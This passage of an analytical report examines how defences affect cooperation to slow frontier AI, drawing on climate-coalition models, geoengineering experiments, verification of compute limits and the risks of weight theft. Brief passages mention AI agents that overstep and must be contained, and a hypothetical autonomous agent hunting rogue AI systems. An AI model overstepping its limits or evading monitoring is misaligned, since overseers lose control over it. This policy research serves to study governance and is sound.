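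But an agreement of three or more countries breaks down if members can reconsider after they have built their adaptation. A country can then leave without setting off another round of adaptation, because the others have already committed to theirs. Only the promise to cut emissions remains, and at most two countries can sustain such a promise.

The breakdown does little damage in the example, because countries that invested less in adaptation still have reason to cut emissions on their own. Breton and Sbragia therefore suggest considering an agreement on adaptation alone, which doesn't depend on a promise that members will later want to break. They acknowledge that there has never been such an agreement.

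The number of countries that join depends on the order of decisions. If countries choose adaptation and emissions at the same time, an agreement on both again has at most two members, because countries can no longer use adaptation to shift the burden of cutting emissions.

How many countries join also depends on how adaptation reduces damage. Breton and Sbragia assume that it offsets a fixed amount of pollution, like a wall of a given height. According to their survey, Rohrer and Rubio (2024) instead assume that it removes a percentage of the damage. If countries adapt after choosing their emissions, at most two join. If they adapt first, an agreement on emissions alone still has two members and one on adaptation alone has at most three, but an agreement on both includes every country, whatever the costs. Rohrer and Rubio don't examine whether members would stay once they had adapted. If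 members would leave, Breton and Sbragia's alternative, an agreement on adaptation alone, would be of little use in this model because at most three countries would join it. Countries can also adapt first in Borrero and Rubio's model, but this doesn't increase the number that join an agreement on both emissions and adaptation.

The following table compares the main results. The gains are relative to having no agreement.

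| Model | Assumption behind the result | Stable size | Welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett (1994) | Members choose their emissions first | Up to all countries | Small when membership is broad |
| Bayramoglu and colleagues | Adaptation makes countries match one another's cuts | 3 or all 10 | About 1.4% on average in either case |
| Finus and colleagues | Countries match cuts, and lower emissions make adaptation less useful | 3 or all 100 | Below 0.25% |
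| Barrett (2020) | Countries make all-or-nothing choices | At least as large as without adaptation | Only part of the possible gain unless all join |
| Borrero and Rubio, emissions covered | Countries match cuts, and adaptation has limited effectiveness | 3 of 100, or all if adaptation is over 99.9% effective | Not assessed |
| Breton and Sbragia, emissions only | Others emit more when one country cuts | At most 2 of 100 | Close to zero |
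| Breton and Sbragia, both measures | Countries adapt first and can't undo it | 2 to all 100 | Costs fall by anything from under 1% to over 99% |
| Rohrer and Rubio, both measures | Countries adapt first, which removes a percentage of damage | All countries | The full possible gain |

### Which assumptions resemble AI

The usual limit of two or three members is much less discouraging for AI than for climate change. Two states or three companies could cover a large part of frontier AI development, unless open-weight models bring many more developers close to the frontier. If the ten-country example had only three countries, all three would still form an agreement. A pact between two equal actors also passes the membership test, because an actor that left would have no remaining agreement to benefit from.

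Having few actors is a disadvantage, however, if defence raises the number of members that an agreement needs. In the earlier example with five AI companies, slowing down costs a company $3 billion and saves each of the five $1 billion, so a pact needs at least four members to leave them better off. If defences reduce the savings by a third, the pact needs all five. If they reduce the savings by half, even a pact of all five costs its members more than it saves them. Barrett's countries could make up for weaker incentives by recruiting more members, but a pact of AI companies would soon have no one left to recruit.

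The assumption of identical countries fits AI badly, because the United States and China differ in their AI capabilities, their defences and what they could lose. As in the two-country example, the better-protected side may refuse equal limits even when an agreement would make the two sides better off in total. Other differences between countries don't necessarily make agreement easier. Studies that Breton and Sbragia review found that, without payments between countries, large agreements require strong differences in more than one respect. However, Lazkano, Marrouch and Nkuiya found that differences in the cost of adaptation alone may encourage countries to join when damage grows faster than emissions, though not when it grows in proportion to them.

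Payments or looser limits could bring the better-protected side into an AI agreement, but they could also encourage the overinvestment in protection that Zehaie warned about.

The winner of an AI race gains an advantage that none of these climate models includes, so leaving an AI agreement is more tempting than the models imply. But rivalry might also lead AI actors to match one another's restraint, since each has less reason to race if the others hold back. This matching would make agreements easier to sustain, as it does in the climate models. Because it would have a different cause, though, it wouldn't follow that broad AI agreements achieve little.

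Sudden loss also changes the membership test. In most of the climate models, one country's departure raises emissions somewhat and leaves everyone somewhat worse off. If a single racing company were enough to cause a disaster, every member would be essential and an agreement of all of them could hold, as in the coordination game described earlier. Barrett's all-or-nothing model comes closest, because one departure can end the agreement. The parties could create a similar effect by threatening to resume racing if anyone leaves, as the two firms do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. For a small group of AI actors who watch one another closely, such a threat is more realistic than the assumption that the others would keep to the agreement after one left.

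Breton and Sbragia's strongest result probably applies to few AI defences. They find large gains from limiting protection because the countries in their model spend far too much on it and it helps nobody else. AI actors might also overspend on expensive defences that mainly protect their owners, but there is little reason to limit software patches or early warnings that also protect others.

Breton and Sbragia's warning about members leaving is more relevant. Governments might agree to slow AI while they rebuild their power grids and secure their networks. Once they had finished, each would lose less from a return to racing, and the agreement might fail as Breton and Sbragia predict. The danger is smaller if new AI systems keep making old defences obsolete, because governments would still need the time a slowdown gives them.

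## Experiments and surveys on protection and climate cooperation

In the climate models, countries care only about their own costs and benefits and weigh them correctly. People often behave differently, so researchers have run experiments in which participants can prevent a shared disaster together but also have another way to escape it. They have also tested whether reading about such protection makes people less willing to support emission cuts. It seldom does, and in some experiments a risky remedy made people cooperate more. But few of the experiments offered protection that is reliable and helps only the actor who buys it, which is the kind that most weakens restraint in the models.

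### Games with private protection

Most of the laboratory studies use some form of public-goods game. Each player gets some money and decides how much to keep and how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. In the basic version, as in the prisoner's dilemma among five AI companies, a contribution costs a player more than it returns to her, so selfish players would pay nothing. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) report in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering* that people in decades of such experiments have paid in more than selfish players would, but less than would be best for the group. In the climate versions, the fund stands for mitigation, and a group that pays in too little risks a disaster that destroys some or all of what its members kept.

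Hasson, Löfgren and Visser (2009), in *Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, studied the choice between mitigation, which made a disaster less likely for the whole group, and adaptation, which helped only the player who bought it. Participants played once, with some groups facing a large disaster and others a smaller one, much as if a defence had already limited the damage. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in mitigation between the two, so any gap could easily be due to chance. They concluded that trust among the players mattered a great deal for cooperation.

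This result is weak evidence that protection is harmless. The experiment compared disasters of different sizes, so it can't show how much people would have mitigated if nobody had been able to adapt. The result is also compatible with the two-actor AI game, in which reducing the loss changes behaviour only if the loss crosses a threshold.

The size of the disaster did matter in an experiment that Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) describe in *Climate Games*. Players knew how much they would lose if a disaster struck, but had to guess how much it would cost to prevent. The researchers told them that the two amounts were unrelated. Players who faced a larger loss still guessed that prevention cost more, and they contributed more, beyond the amount that would have maximised their earnings. A defence that shrinks the expected damage might therefore lead people to assume that prevention costs less,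 and so to do less to prevent the disaster. No model in the previous sections includes this effect.

McEvoy, Haller and Blanco (2019), in *The Role of Non-Binding Pledges in Social Dilemmas with Mitigation and Adaptation*, used a game to test whether unenforceable pledges help groups cooperate. In one version, players could only mitigate together. In the other, they could also pay to protect themselves (adaptation). Some players made pledges before playing. In the first round, pledges did not increase average mitigation when it was the only option. When players could also adapt, pledges led to more mitigation, less adaptation and better results for the group.

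Pledges may have helped because a player who can adapt has to guess whether the others will cooperate or look after themselves, and a promise makes cooperation easier to expect. If so, even a voluntary commitment to slow AI might help among actors who suspect one another of preparing to look after only themselves. But the average effect disappeared over later rounds as players pledged less, although what they pledged still predicted what they invested.

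### Risky remedies that affect everyone

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to cool it, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. It would be cheap compared with cutting emissions, and one country acting alone could cool the whole planet. It might also change rainfall patterns or damage the ozone layer, and it would not remove greenhouse gases from the atmosphere.

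Solar geoengineering by one country would affect all the others, so the country that wants the most cooling could impose it on everyone. Economists call this free-driving. Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, found that players in a laboratory game did this, and that the group ended up with more geoengineering than was good for it. Allowing players to counteract one another's geoengineering led to heavy losses and very unequal earnings. The game did not give players the option of cutting emissions, so it could not test whether the prospect of free-driving would lead people to do so.

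The 2022 experiment by Cherry and colleagues added that choice. They recruited 120 American students, who played 15 rounds in groups of three that changed every round, without communicating. In each round, players had 100 units of experimental money, and the more a group invested in mitigation, the less each member lost. For 63 students, mitigation was the only option in every round. From the sixth round, the other 57 could also use free geoengineering to make up for part of any shortfall. Each group member preferred a different level of geoengineering and lost money if there was too much or too little, but the highest level anyone chose applied to all three.

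In the first five rounds, the two sets of students invested almost the same amount, 47.7 and 48.1 units on average. In the last ten rounds, students with the geoengineering option invested 41.0 and the others 32.6, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.029). Both sets cooperated less over time, as people usually do in such games, but the geoengineering option slowed the decline.

Players also used too much geoengineering, on average 25% more than was best for the group, mostly because of the member who wanted the most. The researchers suggest that players invested more in mitigation to reduce the need for geoengineering, and so limit the harm they could suffer from another player's use of it.

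In that game, everyone knew what geoengineering would do, but Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, made the outcome uncertain. They put 104 participants into groups of four that started with a total of 200 tokens, sometimes divided equally and sometimes not. Each token contributed protected 1% of what every member had left, so 100 tokens from the group removed the danger completely. For 56 participants, contributing was the only protection. The other 48 also had a free geoengineering technology, which any member could deploy on behalf of all four if their group contributed fewer than 100 tokens. If it worked, everyone in the group kept their remaining tokens, but if it failed, they lost them all. Players knew the chance of success before they contributed.

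If players start with 50 tokens each and care only about their own expected earnings, each contributes 10 without the technology and ends up with 16, which is 40% of the remaining 40. If each contributed 25, all four would keep 25. The researchers' model predicts that a technology with a 90% or 50% chance of success reduces the contributions of 10 to zero, and that one with a 30% or 10% chance leaves them unchanged. The results were quite different from these predictions.

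| Chance that the technology works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 | Players who deployed it when their group fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 77.9 | 7.7% | – |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% | 79.5% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% | 15.3% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% | 6.8% |

Contributions rose significantly at every chance of success except 90%, where they fell, but not significantly. When players started with unequal amounts, the increase came mainly from richer players.

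The researchers suspect that players feared a rogue member would deploy the technology even when it was unlikely to work. That fear seems reasonable, since 6.8% of players deployed it at a 10% chance of success (last column). If four players decide independently at that rate, about a quarter of groups contain at least one who deploys it.

A selfish player can then have reason to contribute more. Suppose a group has contributed 95 tokens and a player with 25 left could add the last five. Without the technology, she would keep 20 if she added them and 23.75 (95% of 25) if she didn't, so she holds back. If there is a one-in-four chance that somebody deploys a technology that works only 10% of the time, holding back is worth about 18.4 tokens on average, so she does better by adding the five and keeping 20.

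A technology that works 90% of the time gives her no such reason. Four players who each started with 50 tokens could contribute nothing, deploy it and expect 45 each, compared with the 25 they would keep by preventing the disaster themselves. They would have a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, but most people who care mainly about their earnings would probably accept that risk. Groups still contributed 65 tokens on average. Caution or habit apparently kept people cooperating well past the point where the models predict they would stop.

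Cherry and colleagues conclude that a risky technology can prompt people to cooperate. This applies to remedies people dread, especially ones that others can impose on them. An AI defence like this might be an autonomous agent that hunts rogue AI systems across the internet and disables other systems by mistake. If any state could release such an agent, the others might accept limits on AI so that no state felt the need to release one. The experiments give no reason to expect a bank's secure network to encourage restraint, because people don't fear it.

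### The fear that others will relax

Policymakers may withhold a useful protection because they expect other people to become careless once protected. Andrews, Delton and Kline call this moral hazard anticipation. They tested for both the carelessness and the fear of it in a 2022 experiment, which they also describe in their book.

Participants recruited online played in groups of five, with four citizens and a policymaker. Each citizen had 100 tokens, worth one cent each, and a disaster would wipe these out unless the citizens contributed 160 tokens between them. The policymaker had 60 tokens to lose and could not contribute, but could use geoengineering at no charge, which would either prevent the disaster or do nothing. Only the policymaker knew its chance of success, which was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Citizens learned whether the policymaker had used it.

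A citizen who expects the other three to contribute 40 each keeps 60 of her 100 tokens if she does the same. If she contributes nothing, the group falls short, and she keeps all 100 only if geoengineering works. She should therefore contribute unless she thinks geoengineering has more than a 60% chance of working. A citizen overconfident enough to think so would stop contributing once she heard that the policymaker had used geoengineering.

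Citizens contributed the same amount whether or not the policymaker used geoengineering. Andrews and colleagues ran a second experiment in which some citizens did not know the possible chances of success and so had more room for wishful thinking. They also added a comparison group that was not told about geoengineering. Citizens gave around 50 tokens in every version. Those who were told about geoengineering gave slightly less than those who were not, but the difference was so small that the researchers doubt it means much.

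The policymakers nevertheless acted as if geoengineering would make citizens contribute less. When it had a 90% chance of success, 99% of them used it, but when it had a 10% chance, only 39% did. Someone who fears moral hazard should act this way, because citizens' contributions are essential when geoengineering will probably fail. Some policymakers may instead have thought a 10% chance not worth taking, even for free. Those who refused gave up a chance that geoengineering would work, and citizens did not contribute more as a result.

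The same could happen with AI. A government might refuse to pay for shared defences, or keep quiet about how well they work, because it expects AI companies to speed up in response. If the companies would not have sped up, the public loses the protection without making them any more cautious. However, the fear is better founded for AI companies than it was for these citizens. A citizen could save about 40 cents by relaxing, which gave her no advantage over anyone else, but an AI company that speeds up may take its rivals' customers.

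### Reading about a remedy

Researchers have used survey experiments to test whether learning about a remedy changes what people think or do. Learning that society can adapt to climate change might reassure people, but it might also remind them of droughts and floods and make the threat more vivid. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, tested both ideas with a news article about an irrigation technology. Three groups read different versions, which presented the technology as protection against drought, a way to reduce emissions, or a way to use water more efficiently. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than moderates in the other two groups did, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result. Neither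 experiment gave any sign that discussing adaptation lowers support for mitigation.

Urban, Vačkářová and Badura (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other*, based on five experiments in four countries with 4,800 participants in total. They found no evidence that people treat either adaptation or mitigation as a reason to neglect the other, and weak evidence of the opposite.

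Results for solar geoengineering vary more:

- Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz found that Germans who read about it became more willing to pay for mitigation. Andrews and colleagues explain this by dislike: respondents hated the idea so much that they would pay to prevent it.
- Cherry, Kallbekken, Kroll and McEvoy found that it increased support for a national carbon tax.
- Fairbrother found no effect on Britons' willingness to pay taxes for the climate.
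- Raimi and colleagues found that it reduced Americans' support for mitigation, but the size of the effect depended on the description. A highly optimistic one, which suggested that little else would be necessary, clearly lowered support.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, thought differences in method might explain the disagreement between studies. In some studies, participants knew the subject was climate change, which could have influenced their answers. Others did not separate the effect of mentioning geoengineering from the effect of reminding people about the climate, and several measured only what people said.

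Their own experiment dealt with all three problems. They recruited a broadly representative sample of Americans for a study of "current topics" and analysed the responses of 2,284 people. Everyone read three short texts, one of which was about solar geoengineering, emission cuts or racism, depending on the participant. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts, and could then keep the money or donate it to a climate charity or one of two other charities.

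Of those who read about geoengineering, 15.4% donated to the climate charity, compared with 14.3% of those who read about emission cuts and 14.8% of those who read about neither. Average support for a carbon tax, on a five-point scale, was 3.71 in the geoengineering group, 3.81 in the emission-cuts group and 3.80 in the group that read about neither. Reading about geoengineering did not significantly affect donations, support for the tax, clicks on a climate petition or participants' intentions to reduce their own emissions.

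A null result can mean that a study was too small to detect an effect, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. They ruled out a change of five percentage points or more in the share of people who donated, and a change of 0.21 points or more in support for a carbon tax. They regard this as strong evidence against a meaningful moral hazard. But only about 15% of participants donated to the climate charity, and the data do not rule out a fall of nearly five points, which would have meant losing almost a third of those donors.

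A much larger experiment supports their conclusion. Merk and Wagner (2023), in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, showed messages to about 340,000 people on Facebook and measured whether they engaged with a large American environmental charity. Messages about solar geoengineering or carbon removal generally worked as well as ordinary climate messages, except when the messenger or framing was extreme.

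Carbon removal, or taking carbon dioxide out of the air, may be a better test of whether a reassuring remedy weakens support for emission cuts. It undoes emissions instead of masking their effects, and methods such as planting trees alarm few people. The evidence is mixed here too. Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that learning about carbon removal could weaken support for emission cuts by making climate change seem less threatening. But according to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, Hart and colleagues found no moral hazard in 2022 when they accounted for the effect of just thinking about the climate.

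Most people in these experiments read a few paragraphs about a technology that hardly anyone has used, and balanced descriptions usually had little effect. The optimistic text in the study by Raimi and colleagues raises a concern for AI, because companies that sell defences have a commercial reason to describe them optimistically.

### From participants to negotiators

Governments and companies might relax in response to a new protection even if the public does not. Olaf Corry (2025), in an online discussion of *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions Reductions*, objected to the conclusion that concerns about moral hazard should not discourage geoengineering research. He called this "a huge leap" because it assumes that public opinion decides whether a new remedy delays emission cuts. An oil company that opposes a carbon tax can tell ministers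 that a remedy is on its way, whatever voters think of it. An AI company that opposes limits could make the same argument about new defences.

Public attitudes might still influence what governments can agree to, and many people see no conflict between cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe* (2026), a preprint based on surveys of 27,910 people in nine countries, reports support for both. People who worry about the climate have reason to want both, so this doesn't prove that support for one encourages support for the other. *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* (Bayes, Molden and Druckman, 2025) reports that Republicans favour adaptation more than mitigation. Adaptation can do little to reduce support for emission cuts among people who would have rejected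 them anyway.

The games are closer to a negotiation than surveys are, because each player's earnings depend on what the others do. But players stood to lose only a few dollars, and they could not gain power over one another by refusing to cooperate. None of them negotiated a binding limit with the right to leave without a deal. A closer test for AI would have two teams negotiate such a limit and pay a bonus to whichever team finished ahead. Giving some pairs reliable private protection before the talks, and others none, would show whether protected negotiators accept weaker limits.

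## Monitoring that makes restraint checkable

The protections in those experiments limited players' losses but gave them no information about one another. Some AI monitoring works the same way, but other monitoring lets each party to an agreement check whether the rest are keeping to it. Few would agree to slow down without being able to check this.

### Containing one's own systems and checking a rival's

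A company can monitor its own AI agents to stop any that overstep, as George Kurtz proposes, and a bank can monitor its network for intruders. A company can offer such containment instead of restraint, by telling regulators that they don't need to limit its models because it will catch any that misbehave.

Verification means checking whether another party is following agreed rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that an ideal scheme would also protect both parties' most important secrets. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain that a state could end up at a strategic disadvantage if it holds back while others press on, so it may refuse any limit it can't check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) likewise think that an agreement's political feasibility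 can depend on whether the parties can verify it.

Spending on containment doesn't automatically provide verification. A bank's intrusion alarms provide no information about a training run in another country, and a developer's records of its agents' behaviour are useful to a rival only if the rival can see and trust them. But some equipment could serve both purposes. Many AI chips already have security features that protect their owners against hackers, and Baker and colleagues think that more developed versions could log a chip's activity so that inspectors could analyse it confidentially.

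### How long a breach can stay hidden

In the racing and pacing model described earlier, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers firms that keep each new model internal for a fixed time L before deploying it. Until deployment, rivals can't see the model, and it produces neither profit nor danger. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race for time L before its rival notices and races too. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps permanently because both firms now develop at full speed.

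The paper's Proposition 4 gives the detection lags at which pacing can survive. They depend on the same two cutoffs as before:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing fails however short the lag is.
- If the hazard is between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than some maximum, L*.
- If the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because racing doesn't pay even against a rival that never responds and goes on pacing.

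Both firms racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The following comparison, which is not in the paper, applies the paper's formula to the earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and the same hazard at every distance above the safety threshold. Profits that grow at rate x are worth 1/(3 + hazard − x) per unit of current profit. When both firms pace, profits grow at 0.5 with no hazard, so pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.400.

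Suppose the hazard is 0.8. A firm that races while its rival paces increases its profits at a rate of 1.5. If the rival never noticed, cheating would be worth 1/2.3, or 0.435. If the rival noticed at once, both would race, profits would grow at a rate of 1, and cheating would be worth only 1/2.8, or 0.357. With a lag of L, the value is a weighted average of the two:

B(L) = (1 − w) × 0.435 + w × 0.357, where w = e^(−2.3L)

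A longer lag reduces w and makes cheating more attractive. Cheating beats pacing once w falls below 0.448, which happens when L exceeds about 0.35.

| Hazard | Value of cheating if seen at once | Value of cheating if never seen | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
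| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | Any |

The time unit is arbitrary, so the proportions matter more than the figures. A defence that lowers the hazard by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, shortens the longest tolerable lag by three quarters. If the firms' actual lag is 0.2, pacing holds until they adopt the defence, then fails. Pacing therefore needs faster verification when firms adopt defences that make racing safer, including containment.

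Pacing also requires more reliable verification when the hazard is lower. Suppose inspectors discover some breaches at once and never discover the rest. At a hazard of 0.8, pacing survives even if they miss 55% of breaches, but at 0.6 they can miss only about 17%.

Faster safety progress has the opposite effect. If the defence that cut the hazard to 0.6 also raised g from 0.5 to 0.62, the longest tolerable lag would return to 0.35.

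The tolerable lags are probably too short because they assume that a model can cause a disaster only after its release. If an internal model could cause one earlier, a cheating firm would face the danger sooner and have less to gain. Even so, the practical conclusion is plausible: firms that want to pace can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to embedded outside evaluators.

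### What inspectors would have to see

Outsiders can't measure capability directly, so most proposals start with computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, measures it by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. An international authority monitors training runs above a certain threshold, and those runs may use only approved methods. A separate limit covers further training of existing models, including those trained before the agreement.

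To enforce such a threshold, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are used for. Baker and colleagues say inspectors must confirm that the computing a company or state declares produced the models its owner claims, and that any safety test results are genuine. This would cover models that a company has trained but not released. Inspectors must also check that nobody is doing large-scale computing in secret, in either known or hidden data centres.

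Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Smaller projects could matter more as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing, or to spread training across many sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists both trends among the main difficulties, along with telling permitted from forbidden work when the chips' owner is trying to deceive inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track chips, leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could also be used to break an agreement.

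The methods differ greatly in how close they are to use:

| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Usable with little preparation | Loyal staff may keep quiet or lie |
| National intelligence, including satellites | In use for other purposes, and possible without the other side's consent | Third parties can't easily check the findings |
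| Reporting of computing power to regulators | Usable now | Depends on honest declarations |
| Software that locates chips by signal delay | Near-term | More secure versions built into hardware need research |
| Devices that intercept data between chips or measure their power use | In development, and some could be fitted to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and probably possible to evade for now |
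| Chips that count their own operations, or proof of how a model was trained | Early research | Inspectors can't yet rely on them |
| Better lie detection for interviews | Speculative | Open to abuse |

The ratings of the hardware methods and of reporting draw partly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility. Most of the mechanisms that are nearly ready for use help with monitoring or administration. The ones an international treaty would need most, such as chips that count their own operations, still require research.

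*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic. It concludes that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even if they had to do so very soon, given substantial political will and some cooperation from those being monitored. The two assessments are compatible if early agreements rely more on people than on special chips. But political will may be harder to obtain than the means of verification. *How to Catch a GPU* sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections.

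More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 saying that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development, according to tomsmilton's newsletter article *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

Under Proposition 4, monitoring must also be fast, which readiness ratings don't measure. An employee might report a forbidden training run only after it had finished, whereas a device attached to the chips could reveal it within days. Methods that rely on personnel could therefore be fast enough while racing is very dangerous, but too slow once defences have made racing safer.

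### When seeing a rival's progress speeds up the race

Monitoring a rival can also reveal how close it is to winning the race. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) found that a race between AI teams becomes more dangerous as the teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities.

The three researchers had already published the model in a 2013 report. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, in which case every team gets 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

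Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity e | Capability range μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a team that leads by 0.2 accepts an 80% chance of disaster, because it would lose if it were much more careful. A team that leads by 1 or more can be completely safe. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. That becomes rare as the range of capabilities grows, so secrecy looks much better when μ is 4. With lower enmity and a narrow range, as in the last row, public information is safer than private.

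Whether public information makes a race riskier depends heavily on the assumption that the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) drop that assumption and let luck affect the outcome. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. In their main illustration, public information is riskier than private information only above a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. In less decisive races, public information is safer because even closely matched rivals gain little by cutting corners, and rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less.

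Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate these effects with four historical cases:

- The Soviet Union openly launched the first satellite in October 1957. The United States had been close behind without hurrying, and it now sped up its own programme and launched a satellite within four months.
- South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s, and its programme did not prompt its rivals to build their own.
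- Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and don't try to catch up.
- In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its production of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed it was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly, only to learn in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since the researchers chose them and each has other explanations. The missile race does show that ignorance can be dangerous too, since accurate inspections would have shown the Americans that they were ahead.

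Frontier AI may be the kind of race in which visibility does harm. Emery-Xu and his colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when a technology improves on an existing one and progress is predictable. The leading AI developers are also close together, and Roussel and colleagues find that rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

However, none of these models includes an agreement that inspections could protect. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team settles on a level of safety and can't punish a rival for cutting corners, so a team that finds out its rival is close learns only how much it could gain by cutting corners too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, evenly matched firms can pace because each can see a breach and respond to it. Visibility is therefore most likely to speed up rivals who are close and have no agreement, and to steady rivals who are far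 apart, who overestimate each other, or who have made an agreement they want to keep. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

The parties to an agreement can limit the danger by revealing less. An inspector might report only whether a developer has exceeded the agreed pace, without disclosing its methods or test results. This would still expose a breach but give rivals less help in judging whether a sprint could win.

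### Waiting for the other side to stop

A firm that stops also needs its rival to see that it has stopped. In the imperfect-monitoring model in *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that stopping is permanent and that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped first loses ground and remains exposed to the danger its rival creates. If the delay is too long, neither firm wants to stop first, and both may race until disaster strikes.

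In their numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay exceeds 15 units of time. Their formula implies that a defence that cut the hazard by a quarter would lower this limit to 10. So safer racing requires faster monitoring in this model too, although the two models measure different delays.

Better monitoring can backfire if the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop. Two rational firms could agree to stop on the same day, but each might prefer to continue until it had proof that the other had stopped. With quicker detection, a firm loses less by waiting for that proof.

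In the example, the firms can stop racing even if each sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, because a safe future is worth far more than a race. If detecting that a rival has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, both can stop on an agreed date, since waiting for proof would mean racing for too long. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to wait for the other to stop, so they race forever. Below about 0.6, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. Modest improvements in monitoring might therefore undermine a pause that two governments that deeply distrust each other had agreed to start on a fixed date, while much faster monitoring would let one of them stop first.

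## Hardening: protecting a pause and weakening deterrence

Even if inspectors confirm that a rival has stopped training new models, the rival could still catch up with a paused developer by stealing that developer's existing models. A developer that hardens itself against theft can therefore hold back for longer. But hardening can also protect against sabotage, so a state that was holding back only because it feared sabotage might stop doing so.

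### How theft raises the price of a pause

The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Developing them takes large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. A thief gets the weights without that investment and can also remove the model's safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, but would be held by people who don't face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain developers.

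Suppose a leading developer is twelve months ahead of a rival, and both advance at the same speed. The leader considers a six-month pause that the rival won't join. The table shows where the leader would stand at the end of the six months.

| | Leader keeps going | Leader pauses |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 12 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| Rival steals the weights at the start and builds on them | Level | 6 months behind |
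| Rival copies every new model but can't improve on it | Level | Level |

A pause that uses up half the leader's lead still leaves it in front if its weights are secure, but puts it behind if a rival has stolen them. However, a rival that can only copy has to stop when the leader stops, so the leader loses nothing by pausing, even after a theft. Theft is a bigger obstacle to restraint when the thief can develop the stolen model further, as both the United States and China could.

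Poor security also weakens a joint pause. The side that is behind can catch up by stealing the other side's models. This requires no large training run, so inspectors looking for forbidden training might not notice it.

A developer's lead can also shrink if other secrets leak. RAND has found that research ideas are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race* describes the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom an American jury convicted of economic espionage. He had copied more than a thousand confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers while building AI companies in China.

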